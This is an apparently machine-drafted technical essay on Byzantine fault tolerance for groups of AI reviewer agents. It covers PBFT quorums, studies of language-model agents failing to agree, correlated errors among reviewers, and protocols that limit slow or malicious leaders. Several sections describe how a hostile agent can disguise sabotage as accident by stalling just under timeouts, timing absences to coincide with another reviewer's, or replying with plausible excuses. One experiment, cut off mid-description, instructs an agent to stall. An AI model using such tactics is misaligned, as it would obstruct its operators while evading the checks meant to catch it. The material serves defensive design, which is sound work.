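The arithmetic so far concerns protocols that count replies. Dwork and colleagues proved that under partial synchrony no deterministic protocol of any design can do better. Their argument for Byzantine faults, applied to three reviewers, compares three runs:

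- B has crashed before the start, and every reviewer's starting verdict is "approve". A and C must decide without B, and since all the starting verdicts agree, they decide to install.
- A has crashed before the start, and every starting verdict is "reject". B and C decide to discard.
- Nobody has crashed. A starts with "approve" and B with "reject", but the network delays every message between them. C is Byzantine. It treats A exactly as it did in the run where B had crashed, and B exactly as it did in the run where A had crashed.

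A cannot distinguish the last run from the one in which B had crashed, so A installs the change. B cannot distinguish the last run from the one in which A had crashed, so B discards the change. Replacing each reviewer with a group of up to f replicas extends the result to every n up to 3f.

The proof also shows why signatures do not lower the count here. C puts a genuine signature on everything it sends. A and B could expose C if they compared its signed messages in time, but a protocol that has to tolerate a crashed reviewer cannot make A wait for B.

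For crashes, Dwork and colleagues' argument uses only two groups of up to f replicas each. If the network delays all messages between the groups, each group behaves as though the other had crashed and decides alone.

### How PBFT uses the larger quorum

PBFT is the best-known Byzantine counterpart to Paxos and Raft. Castro and Liskov (1999), in *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance*, presented it as the first protocol of its kind that stays correct in an asynchronous network, although it needs some limit on delays for liveness. One replica, the primary, puts requests in order, and the others check it. With four reviewers as replicas and the proposer as their client, a simplified version runs as follows:

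1. The proposer signs change 212 and sends it to the primary.
2. In the pre-prepare phase, the primary assigns the change a sequence number and sends both to the other three replicas.
3. In the prepare phase, each of them tells all the others which change it has accepted under that number. It refuses a second, different change under the same number.
4. A replica treats the change as prepared once it has the primary's message and 2f matching prepare messages from different replicas. It then sends everyone a commit message.
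5. A replica that has prepared the change carries it out on receiving 2f + 1 matching commit messages, after it has carried out all earlier requests.
6. The proposer accepts the result once f + 1 replicas report the same one, because at least one of them must be honest.

Two different changes can never both become prepared with the same number under one primary. Each would need the backing of 2f + 1 replicas, and any two groups of that size share at least one honest replica, which would not back both.

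The commit phase matters when the replicas replace the primary. Suppose C is the primary and has sent one change to A and D but a different one to B, under the same number. A, C and D complete the protocol for their change, and A carries it out. The replicas then replace C, and the new primary receives messages from B, C and D while A's are late. B and C report B's change and only D reports the one A has carried out, so a majority vote would pick the wrong change. Liskov describes this problem and PBFT's solution, which is to require proof. D holds a certificate, a set of matching signed messages from 2f + 1 replicas. B and C can produce only two signatures for their version, one too few for a certificate.

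In PBFT's prepare and commit phases, the replicas all send messages to one another, so the number of messages grows with the square of n. Even so, a file service that Castro and Liskov built on PBFT ran only 3% slower than a standard unreplicated one when nothing failed. Serving files takes little computation, though. If every replica has to call a language model, the fourth reviewer's call will probably take far more computation than the extra messages.

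PBFT allows any number of faulty clients because the replicas treat their requests consistently, but a faulty client can still write garbage that every replica stores. In the payment service, the proposer is a client, so a proposer that submits a harmful change does not count toward f, and PBFT does nothing to stop the change. PBFT's guarantee also depends on replicas failing independently, so Castro and Liskov recommend giving each one a different implementation, operating system, administrator and root password. Reviewers that share a model break this assumption, and then there is no useful limit on how many can be faulty at once.

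### How the count changes with the assumptions

The figures 2f + 1 and 3f + 1 apply under partial synchrony. Dwork and colleagues compared them with the figures under other timing assumptions, and the table adds the case of a trusted voter. The table gives the smallest number of agents, n, for which some deterministic method tolerates f faults.

| Assumptions | Crashes | Byzantine faults with unforgeable signatures | Byzantine faults without signatures |
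|---|---|---|---|
| Synchronous | Any number of faults | Any number of faults | 3f + 1 |
| Messages within a known limit, processor speeds only partially synchronous | Any number of faults | 2f + 1 | 3f + 1 |
| Partially synchronous messages | 2f + 1 | 3f + 1 | 3f + 1 |
| Asynchronous | Impossible | Impossible | Impossible |
| Trusted voter compares independent answers | f + 1 | 2f + 1 | 2f + 1 |

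Signatures make the largest difference in a synchronous network. In Lamport and colleagues' signed algorithm, every lieutenant signs each new order he receives and passes it on. If a traitorous commander sends "attack" to one lieutenant and "retreat" to another, he is soon exposed because both lieutenants receive both orders signed by him. They then apply the same rule to the two orders and act alike. This works for any number of traitors, provided that lieutenants can detect missing messages, as they can in a synchronous network.

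The algorithm tolerates any number of faults in the sense that honest lieutenants always use the same value from a given sender. If reviewers each broadcast a verdict this way and then take a majority, the honest ones will all count the same votes, but dishonest reviewers can still choose the result if they are the majority.

A trusted voter removes the need for the replicas to agree among themselves. If the reviewers send their verdicts to one program, which installs or discards the change in every region, C can give that program only one verdict and gains nothing by equivocating. Among 2f + 1 answers, at least f + 1 are honest, and the voter can act as soon as f + 1 answers match. It needs no deadline, because the honest answers will eventually be enough on their own. If faulty replicas can only stop responding, one answer is enough, so f + 1 replicas are sufficient to tolerate f crashes.

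Majority voting also assumes that honest replicas give the same answer. If one of A and B approves and the other rejects, the faulty reviewer, C, casts the deciding vote. All regions then take the same action, but C determines which action they take.

The voter must not fail either. If it crashes, every region stops, and if it is Byzantine, it can report a false result even when every reviewer is honest. Designers can replicate the voter, but then its copies have to agree, and under partial synchrony, tolerating f Byzantine copies again requires 3f + 1 in total. Some protocols require a different number because they give each replica a small piece of trusted hardware or set separate limits for crashes and Byzantine faults.

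When messages are unsigned, approximate agreement requires as many agents as exact agreement. Lamport and colleagues found that more than two-thirds of the generals must be loyal even if they need only attack within ten minutes of one another.

### Agents that do not follow the protocol

All these counts assume that all but f replicas follow the protocol exactly. PBFT also requires the replicas to be deterministic, so that the same request always produces the same result. Language models fit this requirement poorly, because four honest agents asked to write the same incident report may produce four different texts. The client would then never receive the f + 1 identical results it needs.

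Liskov describes an older remedy in Harp, a replicated file system whose copies would have diverged if each had used its own clock to record when a file last changed. The primary copy computed the result in advance and sent it to the others with the request. In an agent system, one agent can likewise write the text while the others agree on that exact version. If the writer may be Byzantine, the others also have to check the text.

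The problem is harder when the agents themselves run the protocol by following written instructions. *Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) tested whether groups of language-model agents could agree on a number. Each honest agent starts with a random whole number from 0 to 50 and has no reason to prefer any result. In each round, every agent proposes a number to all the others with a short justification, reads their proposals and votes to stop or continue. The game ends when two-thirds of all agents vote to stop, or after 50 rounds. Agreement is valid only if all honest agents hold the same number and one of them started with it.

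One study tested groups of 4, 8 and 16 agents running Qwen3-8B or Qwen3-14B, two fairly small models from 2025. With no Byzantine agent present, the groups reached valid agreement in 41.6% of runs.

| Runs with no Byzantine agent | Valid agreement |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 15.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.4% |
| Groups of 4 | 46.6% |
| Groups of 16 | 33.3% |
| Qwen3-14B, warned that Byzantine agents may exist | 59.1% |
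| Qwen3-14B, not warned | 75.4% |

Berdoz and colleagues say they ran each setting 25 times, but they also report 600 runs in total for this part, which would be 50 for each of the twelve combinations of model, group size and prompt. They do not explain the discrepancy. With either number, the gap between the two models is too large to be chance.

These are poor results for an easy problem. The simulated network is synchronous and delivers every message, so if each agent announced its starting number and then adopted the smallest number announced, all would hold the same valid number after one round. An ordinary program could do this every time. The agents had no such rule and had to improvise one, so the experiment provides little evidence about how a classical protocol would perform with language models inside it, but it does show that telling agents to agree can't replace a protocol.

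The warning lowered success even though no agents were Byzantine, and agents without it reached agreement in about half the time. The comparison slightly overstates the effect of a warning, because the alternative prompt tells agents that all of them are honest and that they should trust one another. Berdoz and colleagues describe this prompt as one that leaves out Byzantine agents. The experiment didn't test a prompt with neither the warning nor the reassurance, so the effect of saying nothing remains unknown.

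In a further test, Berdoz and colleagues put one to four Byzantine agents among eight honest ones, all running Qwen3-14B. Even one Byzantine agent made the success rate collapse. The researchers report that most failures were due to lost liveness, though they give no exact share. The groups usually reached the 50-round limit without agreeing and rarely settled on an invalid number.

A single Byzantine agent could not have blocked the stopping vote by itself, because six votes end the game in a group of nine and the other eight agents were honest. Part of the explanation may be the instructions, which tell honest agents to vote "stop" once all the honest agents appear to propose the same number. An agent cannot tell whether another agent with a different number is Byzantine or is honest and has not yet agreed. A quorum rule avoids this problem because it lets a replica act on n − f matching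 replies, regardless of which f replicas are left out.

The Byzantine agents in these tests could not equivocate, because each had to send the same message to everyone. They also could not forge identities or suppress messages. This rules out the attack that splits the three reviewers, so the tests do not show whether 3f + 1 agents are enough. Under these conditions, even the smallest-number rule would bring all the honest agents to one number, however many Byzantine agents took part. A Byzantine agent could at most get its own number chosen. In the experiment, however, the honest agents usually failed to agree on any number.

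*Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (2026) found that prompted agents again failed to agree, even when their number was well above the 3f + 1 minimum. It then wrapped the agents in classical filters, ordinary code that discards the most extreme numbers an agent receives before it makes its next proposal. The filters restored agreement when every agent could communicate with every other. A local version of the filter improved agreement in sparser networks that met a condition on their connections.

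An agent that ignores the stopping rule or changes its number without reason is faulty by the classical definition. If every agent in a group may do so, the number of faulty agents, f, can be as large as the total, n, and adding agents cannot restore the guarantee. If code handles the counting, the signatures and the quorum, the model supplies only the verdict.

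## Wrong answers from agents that follow the protocol

A verdict can be wrong even when every message is honest and the code counts the votes correctly. Suppose the payment service has four reviewers and a quorum of three, and change 212 contains a bug that will charge some customers twice. Reviewers A, B and D read the change, miss the bug and sign "approve". They follow the protocol exactly, answering on time and telling everyone the same thing, and every region installs the change.

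Researchers classify wrong answers from agents that follow the protocol in three ways. *The Six Sigma Agent* treats them as crash faults. Lee and colleagues count them as Byzantine, and so does Mittal, although he thinks the usual Byzantine defences suit them badly. *The Honest Quorum Problem* (He and Yu, 2026) puts them in a third category, epistemic faults, which it defines as wrong judgements by agents that follow the protocol. The classification affects how many agents a system needs and what its designers have to measure.

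### What each classification costs

*The Six Sigma Agent* describes a system from the company Lyzr that splits a job into small steps, has several agents (five by default) do each step, and takes the most common answer. The paper classifies the agents' failures as crashes, arguing that language models do not try to defeat the vote and rarely all make the same mistake. The system therefore uses 2f + 1 agents to tolerate f failures, instead of 3f + 1.

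The label does not fit agents that send wrong answers, because a crashed agent sends nothing. However, 2f + 1 agents are still enough for this design, even against Byzantine faults, provided that the single program that collects and votes on the answers can be trusted. Reviewers that exchange votes directly, as in the payment service, need more agents. In Lyzr's system, the voter relies partly on a language model. Ordinary software groups answers with similar meanings, and a model then picks the final answer from the largest group.

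Counting mistaken agents as Byzantine lets one design cover mistakes, lies and equivocation without explaining why agents err. But it requires the most agents, because f must include every agent that might be mistaken at the same time, plus any that an attacker controls. He and Yu add that this approach loses the useful distinction between a reviewer that wrongly approves, which can help a harmful change through, and one that wrongly rejects, which can only hold up a good change.

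The epistemic class treats these two risks separately and can work with fewer agents. But designers must measure how often agents err together, and the guarantee is only as reliable as that measurement.

### What a vote can correct

Suppose five agents each err on 5% of tasks, independently of one another, and always give the same wrong answer when they err. The majority is wrong if at least three of them err:

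- Exactly three err: 10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² = 0.1128%
- Exactly four err: 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 = 0.0030%
- All five err: 0.05⁵ = 0.00003%

The total is about 0.12%, so the five agents together do better than a single agent that errs on 1% of tasks.

Now suppose that all five agents consult the same manual, and that an outdated page misleads all of them on 1% of tasks. The majority is wrong on that 1% and on 0.12% of the rest, or about 1.1% in total. With thirteen agents, independent errors would produce a wrong majority on only about one task in a million, but the total would still be just over 1%. Adding more agents cannot bring it below 1%, because they all read the same page.

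*The Six Sigma Agent* claims that expanding contested votes from five agents to thirteen lowers the error rate much further, to 3.4 per million, the manufacturing standard the system is named after. According to an appendix, the error figures come from the binomial formula used above, so they are calculated from an assumed 5% error rate rather than measured. For thirteen agents, the formula gives about 1.0 per million, and 3.4 is the target. The paper is also inconsistent about when it expands a vote. Its stated rule accepts any answer with at least 60% of the votes, so three matching wrong answers out of five would pass without expansion, and the error rate would stay at 0.12%. But its case studies expand votes split three to two and even four to one.

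The paper does consider correlated errors. On its scale, 0 means that agents err independently and 1 means that they always err together. It reports a correlation of 0.42 between runs of the same model, 0.18 when the runs use different settings for randomness, and about 0.08 between different model families, but does not explain how it measured them. Its formula for the error rate with correlation ρ is:

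(1 − ρ) × (error rate with independent agents) + ρ × (error rate of one agent)

With ρ = 0.08 and a 5% error rate, the second term is 0.4%, or 4,000 errors per million, however many agents vote. The paper nevertheless concludes that its design can tolerate a correlation of about 0.99. This is an algebraic mistake, because the expression it evaluates gives the share of cases that must be free of correlation. Solved correctly for thirteen agents, the formula allows a correlation of only about 0.00005.

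*The Six Sigma Agent* concedes that voting cannot correct a bias all the agents share. In its tests, voting failed only on tasks that were ambiguous or required specialist knowledge none of the agents had.

### Why separately built agents err together

Software engineers met this problem long before language models. In N-version programming, separate teams each write a version of the same program, and the system runs all the versions and compares their results. The method assumes that the versions will rarely fail on the same input. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in an experiment published in 1986 and found that separately written versions can fail together, as *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (He and Yu, 2026) recounts. He and Yu attribute such failures to shared specifications and difficult inputs.

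Difficult inputs can do a lot of damage even if the agents have no contact and no common source. Suppose each agent still errs on 5% of tasks overall, but on 1% of the easy nine-tenths and 41% of the hard tenth. On any one task, the agents err independently.

| Agents voting | Errors independent, all tasks equally hard | Common cause added on 1% of tasks | One task in ten is hard |
|---|---|---|---|
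| 1 | 5% | 5.95% | 5% |
| 5 | 0.12% | 1.1% | 3.3% |
| 13 | 0.0001% | 1.0% | 2.5% |

With the hard tasks included, five agents are only slightly better than one. A designer who knew only the 5% average would expect an error rate of 0.12% and get one almost thirty times as high.

AI agents may also share training data, prompts, search indexes, tools and providers. He and Yu cite several measurements by other groups. Denisov-Blanch and others found that polling models about factual claims can fail to improve on a single answer and can amplify shared misconceptions. Turkmen and others found that gains from majority voting level off below what independent errors would predict. The Code Triangle study found that errors in model-written code cluster, and that mixing models makes the results more robust. None of these findings gives a general figure for how often two models err together, which would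 depend on the tasks.

In *The Inverse-Wisdom Law*, Shehata and Li (2026) studied a different way for errors to spread. They arranged three agents in a chain, where the first proposes an answer, the second audits it, and the third writes the final version. If the proposed answer is wrong, the auditor may miss the error and the third agent repeat it, or the auditor may correct the error and the third agent reject the correction. If the auditor catches 90% of errors and the third agent rejects 40% of corrections, those rejections alone leave 36% of the errors in place. With a perfect auditor, rejections would leave 40% in place, because there would be more corrections to reject.

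Shehata and Li ran 36 experiments, with 12,804 runs in total, using Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. They report that changing only the last agent, with the same input, could shift the final error rate by about 68 percentage points. They conclude that adding agents from the same model family entrenches errors, but the evidence for this is weak. The chains had three agents, so the claim about longer chains depends on a formula. One factor in that formula is defined as the observed error rate divided by the predicted one, so the formula will fit any result. The experiments also provide little evidence about independent voting, because each agent in a chain reads what earlier agents wrote. They do give a reason to keep reviewers from seeing one another's verdicts before they vote.

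### What agreement cannot prove

In *The Honest Quorum Problem*, He and Yu ask what a quorum can establish if its members may be honestly mistaken. They first prove that agreement does not imply a valid decision, by constructing a case much like that of change 212. No agent is Byzantine, but enough reviewers sign the same wrong approval to form a quorum, and a correct consensus protocol delivers the wrong decision to everyone on time.

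They then prove that no rule that only counts votes can guarantee validity:

1. Take any such rule that sometimes approves a change, and pick a voting record that it would approve. The record shows who voted, how they voted and their signatures.
2. Because reviewers can be mistaken, the same record could arise whether the change is harmless or harmful.
3. The rule depends only on the record, so it gives the same result in both cases.
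4. It therefore approves the harmful change.

This argument still applies when more votes are required, since even a unanimous vote may be mistaken. But the proof does not show that voting is useless, because it places no restriction on the reviewers' errors and so includes the case in which they all approve a harmful change every time. Any known limit on how often they err together would exclude that case.

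The 1% floor in the earlier calculation is an example of a more general result. If a group of identical reviewers is large enough to form a quorum by itself, any event that makes all of them approve the same harmful change will cause the change to pass. Harmful approvals are therefore at least as frequent as such events, and adding more copies of the reviewer does not make the events rarer. Requiring votes from outside the group as well would remove this particular floor.

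Lamport and colleagues observed that processors can agree perfectly on a meaningless radar reading, so a system needs something besides votes. He and Yu list four options: an exact test of validity, a trusted verifier, independently justified evidence, or a limit on how many agents will wrongly approve the same thing. For change 212, a program could charge a dummy customer and count the payments, which would expose the bug regardless of what the reviewers thought.

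### Allowances for false approvals and unusable votes

Many decisions have no such test, so He and Yu develop the limit on wrong approvals. They keep f for Byzantine agents and add two allowances, which count only agents that follow the protocol:

- The allowance for shared false approval, e, limits how many of these agents approve the same invalid proposal. The probability that more than e do so is at most a chosen risk, such as 5%.
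- The allowance for unusable votes, u, limits how many fail to give a valid proposal a vote that counts. They may reject it, abstain, reply too late or describe it in a way that does not match the other votes. The probability that more than u do so is also at most a chosen risk.

Late replies are benign faults and wrongful rejections are epistemic ones, but u includes both because they have the same effect on the quorum.

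With n agents and a quorum of q votes, the system has to meet three conditions:

- **q > f + e.** Even if every Byzantine agent joins the mistaken ones, an invalid proposal falls short of a quorum.
- **2q − n > f.** This is the usual overlap condition for Byzantine quorums, which prevents conflicting decisions. Mistaken agents do not make it stricter, because they do not equivocate.
- **q ≤ n − f − u.** A valid proposal can still reach a quorum if the Byzantine agents refuse to vote.

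He and Yu illustrate the conditions with two groups of seven agents, of which one may be Byzantine. The figures for e and u are invented, with a risk of 5% for each.

| | Seven copies of one model | Seven agents from three model families |
|---|---|---|
| Shared false approvals allowed for (e) | 5 | 2 |
| Unusable votes allowed for (u) | 2 | 1 |
| Smallest quorum that stops invalid proposals | 7 | 4 |
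| Smallest quorum that prevents conflicting decisions | 5 | 5 |
| Largest quorum that a valid proposal can reach | 4 | 5 |
| Workable quorum | None | 5 |

The copies need a threshold of seven votes to stop a bad proposal, but only four votes are guaranteed for a good one. To stop bad proposals and still pass good ones, n must exceed 2f + e + u, which is impossible with these copies because e + u always equals n. Adding more copies would not help if the errors grew in proportion.

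Separate allowances reduce the number of agents the mixed group needs. Counting its mistaken members as Byzantine would require 3(f + e) + 1, or ten agents. With the allowances, six agents and a quorum of four would satisfy all the conditions, provided that e and u remained at 2 and 1 in the smaller group. The reduction depends on mistaken agents voting only once. A reviewer that restarts without its memory and votes differently the second time counts toward f.

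Measuring e is the difficult part. An allowance with a 5% risk may be too small for one harmful proposal in twenty, and that is a loose standard for a service that handles payments. Stricter standards require far more testing. If none of 500 harmful test proposals exceeds the allowance, we can conclude with 95% confidence that the risk is at most about 0.6%. Establishing a limit of one in a million would take about three million such tests. He and Yu acknowledge that a few hundred examples cannot justify such a claim.

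The measurement also applies only to the agents and tasks tested. An attacker who knows which tasks the designers used can look for others on which the agents err together more often. He and Yu suggest repeating the tests about every 30 days and whenever a model, search source or tool changes.

### Tracing votes back to their evidence

In *The Illusion of Independent Quorums*, He and Yu look at where reviewers get their information and define the "structural epistemic cut" as the smallest number of underlying faults that could together reach enough reviewers to approve an action. Suppose approval requires three votes out of five. If three reviewers rely on the same outdated monitoring data, one fault can reach all three, so the cut is one. If every reviewer has a separate source, the cut is three.

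The cut depends on how far back the designers trace the reviewers' sources. If two reviewers must both approve and they query different services, the cut appears to be two, but it is only one if both services read from the same database. Finding more shared sources can therefore lower the cut but never raise it.

Adding reviewers does not increase the number of faults needed to get a wrong answer approved if the required number of approvals stays the same. Faults that could mislead three of five reviewers can still mislead the same three when there are seven. Designers have to separate the reviewers' sources or require more approvals to raise that number.

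He and Yu propose a controller that checks which sources the reviewers actually used and blocks an approved action if the cut is too low. It treats unknown sources as shared, which is a sensible precaution, but the cut covers only the faults that the designers have listed. Reviewers with separate evidence can still make the same mistake because their training data overlaps, and a false record of the evidence's origin can make the cut look higher than it is.

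To test the idea, He and Yu prepared 120 tasks in five areas, including deleting infrastructure, changing security rules and granting access. Eighty of the proposed actions are unsafe and forty are safe. Each task comes with three packages of evidence, and any accurate package is enough for a correct decision. For the unsafe actions, one package is false. In one task, an agent proposes deleting a copy of a database. The false package shows no active queries, while the other two correctly show that the copy is in use.

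The plan is to compare three reviewers that all receive the false package with three that each receive a different package, using either one model or three. He and Yu have fixed the tasks and procedure but report no runs with real models. Their published results come from a separate simulation, which gave these rates of unsafe approval when a fault was present:

| Simulated reviewers | Two of three must approve | All three must approve |
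|---|---|---|
| Same model, same evidence | 97.3% | 74.4% |
| Different models, same evidence | 96.8% | 72.7% |
| Same model, separate evidence | 6.7% | 0.1% |
| Different models, separate evidence | 6.7% | 0.1% |

The simulation contained only labels for language models, not the models themselves, so these figures do not show that using different models is pointless. A reviewer with false evidence erred with a probability set in advance. For one type of fault that probability was 94%, and it follows from this setting that at least two of three reviewers err together 99% of the time. Real models might differ in whether they notice that a reading looks out of date. He and Yu say that the simulation only checks their program against the theory, and they leave testing real models to future work.

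### Semantic Quorum Assurance

*Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) proposes a complete approval system for agents that manage cloud infrastructure. He and Yu wrote this and two other preprints at OpenKedge, and *The Honest Quorum Problem* places the work in an OpenKedge research programme. Agreement among the three papers is therefore not independent confirmation.

Their motivating example is an agent that has to free disk space. It finds a backup directory named "active", takes this to mean backups still in progress, and deletes the contents, which are the only current restore points. The agent has permission to delete files, and an ordinary consensus protocol would faithfully repeat the deletion on every machine. Under Semantic Quorum Assurance, the proposal would first go through these steps:

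1. The agent lists the exact operations and the conditions that must still hold afterwards. It attaches a signed record of its evidence.
2. The control software scores the potential harm. It uses the worst of several risks instead of their average, so an irreversible deletion can score high even if the data is not confidential. Thin or outdated evidence raises the score.
3. A fixed procedure selects reviewers with different models and roles, such as security auditor or database administrator. No two may have an error correlation above a limit, which becomes stricter as the score rises.
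4. The reviewers work in isolation, with no power to change the infrastructure, and sign their votes.
5. The software weights each approval by the reviewer's authority in the field and its calibrated confidence. The required total rises with the score, and reviewers in certain roles can veto the action.
6. A separate gate repeats the selection procedure and checks the signatures before it allows the action.

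The limit on correlation between pairs does not determine how often a larger group errs together. Suppose three reviewers each wrongly approve 10% of harmful changes, and each pair does so together on 1%, as often as independent reviewers would. The pairwise correlation is then zero, but all three could err together on 1% of harmful changes, if it is the same 1% for every pair, or never, if each pair errs on a different 1%. He and Yu recognise this and estimate the remaining risk from the combinations of errors they observed in separate test cases.

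In tests on 500 scenarios modelled on infrastructure work, a prototype reduced unsafe approvals from 18.5% with one reviewing agent to 0.3%, with a median delay of 1.45 to 4.12 seconds, depending on the level of risk. The safety figures exclude ambiguous scenarios, where *The Six Sigma Agent* found that voting failed. Diversity alone probably does not explain so large a drop. If five fully independent agents each wrongly approved 18.5% of unsafe changes, a simple majority would still approve 4.7%. The weighted threshold and the vetoes probably account for much of the reduction, and stricter rules like these tend to block more good changes as well.

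## Deliberate failures that look accidental

A hostile agent can make deliberate harm look like an accident. Suppose reviewer C's verdict on change 212 arrives forty seconds late. C's model provider may have been overloaded, or someone who had taken control of C may have held the same verdict back. The other reviewers receive identical messages at identical times in both cases, so no rule they apply to those messages can penalize the saboteur without also penalizing the overloaded reviewer.

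A longer record helps expose a saboteur only if its pattern of failures differs from an honest reviewer's. If honest reviewers miss 2% of their deadlines, a reviewer that misses 30% stands out, but a saboteur that chooses which 2% to miss does not. However, an observer who knows which changes matter most might notice that the late verdicts all concern security fixes. To avoid that, the saboteur would have to spread its delays as evenly as accidental ones, which would then do little more harm than accidents. The saboteur therefore gains its advantage from the aspects of honest behaviour that observers cannot predict or do not measure.

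Researchers have usually treated crashes and omissions as accidents. According to *A computer scientist looks at game theory*, it makes no sense to view these faults as strategic, because nobody behind them has an interest in the outcome. The field has instead favoured algorithms that work regardless of the adversary's payoffs or the probability of faults. Their guarantees still hold when a node goes silent deliberately, but estimates of how often faults will occur and coincide do not, because a saboteur can choose when to cause them.

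A faulty machine can slow down a whole system while sending valid messages, never missing a timeout, and doing only what a correct machine might do in similar circumstances. In *Prime*, Amir, Coan and colleagues (2011) named this a Byzantine performance failure and described it as a strategy for an adversary that controls Byzantine machines, not as a new class of fault. Judged by behaviour alone, such a machine may commit only benign faults, or none that the protocol recognises.

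### A leader that answers just before the timeout

Suppose a replicated service handles one operation at a time. Its leader normally takes 20 milliseconds per operation, so the service completes 50 a second. The other replicas replace the leader if an operation takes longer than two seconds. A malicious leader can stretch each operation to 1.9 seconds, which cuts throughput by about 99%, to roughly 0.5 operations a second, without being replaced. A timeout of 200 milliseconds would force the leader to complete at least five operations a second, but the replicas would then also replace honest leaders whenever the network was slow.

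The problem remains when the system handles many requests at once. In PBFT, each replica keeps a queue of requests that it has forwarded to the leader, but it times only the oldest. Replacing the leader takes votes from 2f + 1 of the 3f + 1 replicas, so a leader keeps its position as long as f + 1 correct replicas see their oldest request completed in time. Amir and colleagues calculated that this requires the leader to complete at most f + 1 requests per timeout, or only one if those replicas have identical queues. With four replicas and a two-second timeout, the leader can therefore limit the system to between 0.5 and 1 request a second, however many are waiting.

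Timing every request would create a different problem, because the replicas cannot determine how fast a correct leader could work under the current load. If the service can complete 50 requests a second and 150 arrive together, even a perfect leader needs three seconds, and the replicas would remove it after two.

PBFT also doubles the timeout whenever the replicas change leaders and has no mechanism for reducing it, so an attacker can raise it by disrupting the network for a while. Five leader changes raise a two-second timeout to 64 seconds. If the disruption ends while a malicious replica is the leader, that replica can delay requests for about a minute without missing a deadline.

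In 2005, the US defence research agency DARPA had a team attack Steward, a Byzantine-tolerant replication system designed by Amir and colleagues. Steward remained safe and live in every test, but one attack cut its performance to 20% of its potential. When the designers analysed that attack, they found they could slow Steward to about 1% of its potential.

Measurements of PBFT show a similar collapse. *Making Byzantine Fault Tolerant Systems Tolerate Byzantine Failures*, a slide deck by Clement, Marchetti and colleagues, reports that PBFT handles 62,000 operations a second at best. A faulty leader reduced that to 1,000, and in a separate test a faulty replica reduced it to 250. PBFT guarantees that requests eventually complete, but not how quickly, so a system can meet the guarantee and still be too slow to be useful to its customers.

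### How Prime and Aardvark limit a slow leader

Prime, the protocol that Amir and colleagues built in response, gives the leader a job of fixed size. A request reaches its place in the order as follows:

1. The replica that receives a request numbers it and sends it to the others.
2. Every replica regularly broadcasts a short summary of the requests it has.
3. The leader regularly bundles the latest summary from each replica into one ordering message.
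4. The replicas agree on the bundle in rounds like PBFT's, and a fixed rule turns it into an order of execution.

The leader's ordering message does not grow with the workload, so the replicas can work out how long it should take. They measure the travel times between one another, calculate an acceptable response time, and replace the leader unless it meets that standard for at least one correct replica. One is enough because a correct replica forwards the message to all the others as soon as it arrives.

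If the network is stable enough, Prime guarantees an upper limit on the time between a correct replica receiving a request and the correct replicas executing it. Amir and colleagues report that, in the configurations they tested, Prime performed competitively without faults and about ten times better than existing protocols under attack. However, Prime requires a stronger assumption about the network than PBFT does. PBFT needs message delays to have some limit, known or not, whereas Prime needs the delays of its small, time-critical messages to vary by no more than a known amount. A larger allowance for this variation protects honest leaders from being wrongly replaced, but it also lets a malicious leader delay requests for longer.

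*Making Byzantine Fault Tolerant Systems Tolerate Byzantine Faults* (Clement, Wong and colleagues, 2009) presents Aardvark, a modified PBFT in which replicas require each leader to reach at least 90% of the best throughput seen under a set number of recent leaders. After five seconds, the requirement starts to rise by 1% at each regular checkpoint, so every leader eventually falls short and is replaced. A separate timer gives the leader 40 milliseconds to send each proposal. This limit doubles when the timer expires but returns to its starting value once a valid proposal arrives, which prevents the permanent growth seen in PBFT. Amir and colleagues warn that if the starting value is too low for the network, the reset may shorten the timeout just when it has become long enough, and the replicas will begin replacing correct leaders again.

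Neither protocol checks why a leader is slow, so an honest but overloaded machine loses the lead just as a malicious one does. Clement and colleagues found that changing leaders takes about as much work as an ordinary round of agreement, so replacing an honest leader by mistake adds little overhead.

Aardvark reached a peak of 38,667 requests a second, 37% below PBFT's peak on the same hardware. The difference shrinks as requests take longer to process. Clement and colleagues calculated that if each request needed 100 microseconds of processing, a protocol with twice PBFT's overhead would lose only about 12% of its throughput. A call to a language model takes thousands of times longer, so agent systems could adopt the more robust protocol with almost no relative loss of throughput.

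The leader's workload in Prime is harder to copy when the leader is an AI agent. If the agent drafts a plan or reads a long file, its honest response time might range from seconds to minutes, and a saboteur can delay its responses within that range without being noticed. Following Prime's approach, a system could use ordinary code for the timed work of ordering requests and leave model calls to the replicas, where a quorum can proceed without waiting for the slowest.

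### Messages missing for some recipients

A faulty component can also withhold messages from only some recipients, so that the loss looks like a network fault. Amir and colleagues describe a case in an optional mode of PBFT, in which clients send their requests to all the replicas and the leader circulates only short fingerprints of them. With four replicas, one of them faulty, a malicious client can send its request to just two of the three correct ones. The third learns the request's place in the order but not its contents, so it cannot execute any later request until it recovers the missing one.

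Prime repairs such gaps without asking who caused them. When a replica appears to lack a request, three of the replicas that hold it each send a coded piece half the size of the original, and any two pieces are enough to rebuild it. One faulty replica can withhold its piece without effect. (For larger systems, 2f + 1 replicas send pieces and any f + 1 are enough.)

Prime also handles a leader that sends its ordering messages on time but leaves out the newest summaries, which delays recent requests. Each replica checks that the leader's next message contains at least as much information as the summary that replica last sent. Aardvark has a comparable rule for a leader that ignores one client. A replica calls for a new leader if it has forwarded a client's request and then sees two requests from another client ordered ahead of that one.

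Relaying can recover a message that some correct replica has, but it can't supply a vote that only the saboteur can cast. Suppose the payment service has four reviewers and a quorum of three. A and B always approve, and ordinary outages make D unavailable for 20 of 1,000 valid changes. If C also missed 20 at random, C and D would both be absent for only about 0.4 changes on average. A hostile C can instead vote whenever D does and stay silent whenever D is absent. C's attendance record then matches D's, but C has held up 20 changes.

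Each time, D's outage was already the one fault the design could tolerate. Someone who compared the two attendance records would see that C and D are always absent together. A shared cause, such as a model provider that serves both, could also produce that pattern.

### An assistant who is never free

AI agents can also obstruct work by giving plausible excuses. An agent that replies immediately with an excuse triggers no timeout, and even a detector that watches for missing protocol messages would find nothing wrong. Chugh, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Agentic Societies Need a Social Harness* by having a professor's agent arrange a 30-minute staff meeting with the agents of three, five or seven teaching assistants. Each agent could see only its own user's calendar, and every case had several workable times.

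In experiment E4, Chugh and colleagues told one assistant's agent to stall by replying promptly with reasons why its user could not meet. They tested one team that used GPT-5.4 for every agent and another that used Claude Opus 4.8 for the professor's agent and GPT-5.4 for the assistants' agents. The agents communicated either in private conversations with the professor's agent, which kept all the conversations in one shared context, or in a group chat that delivered messages to everyone in the same order. The table shows how often the teams booked the meeting with and without the staller.

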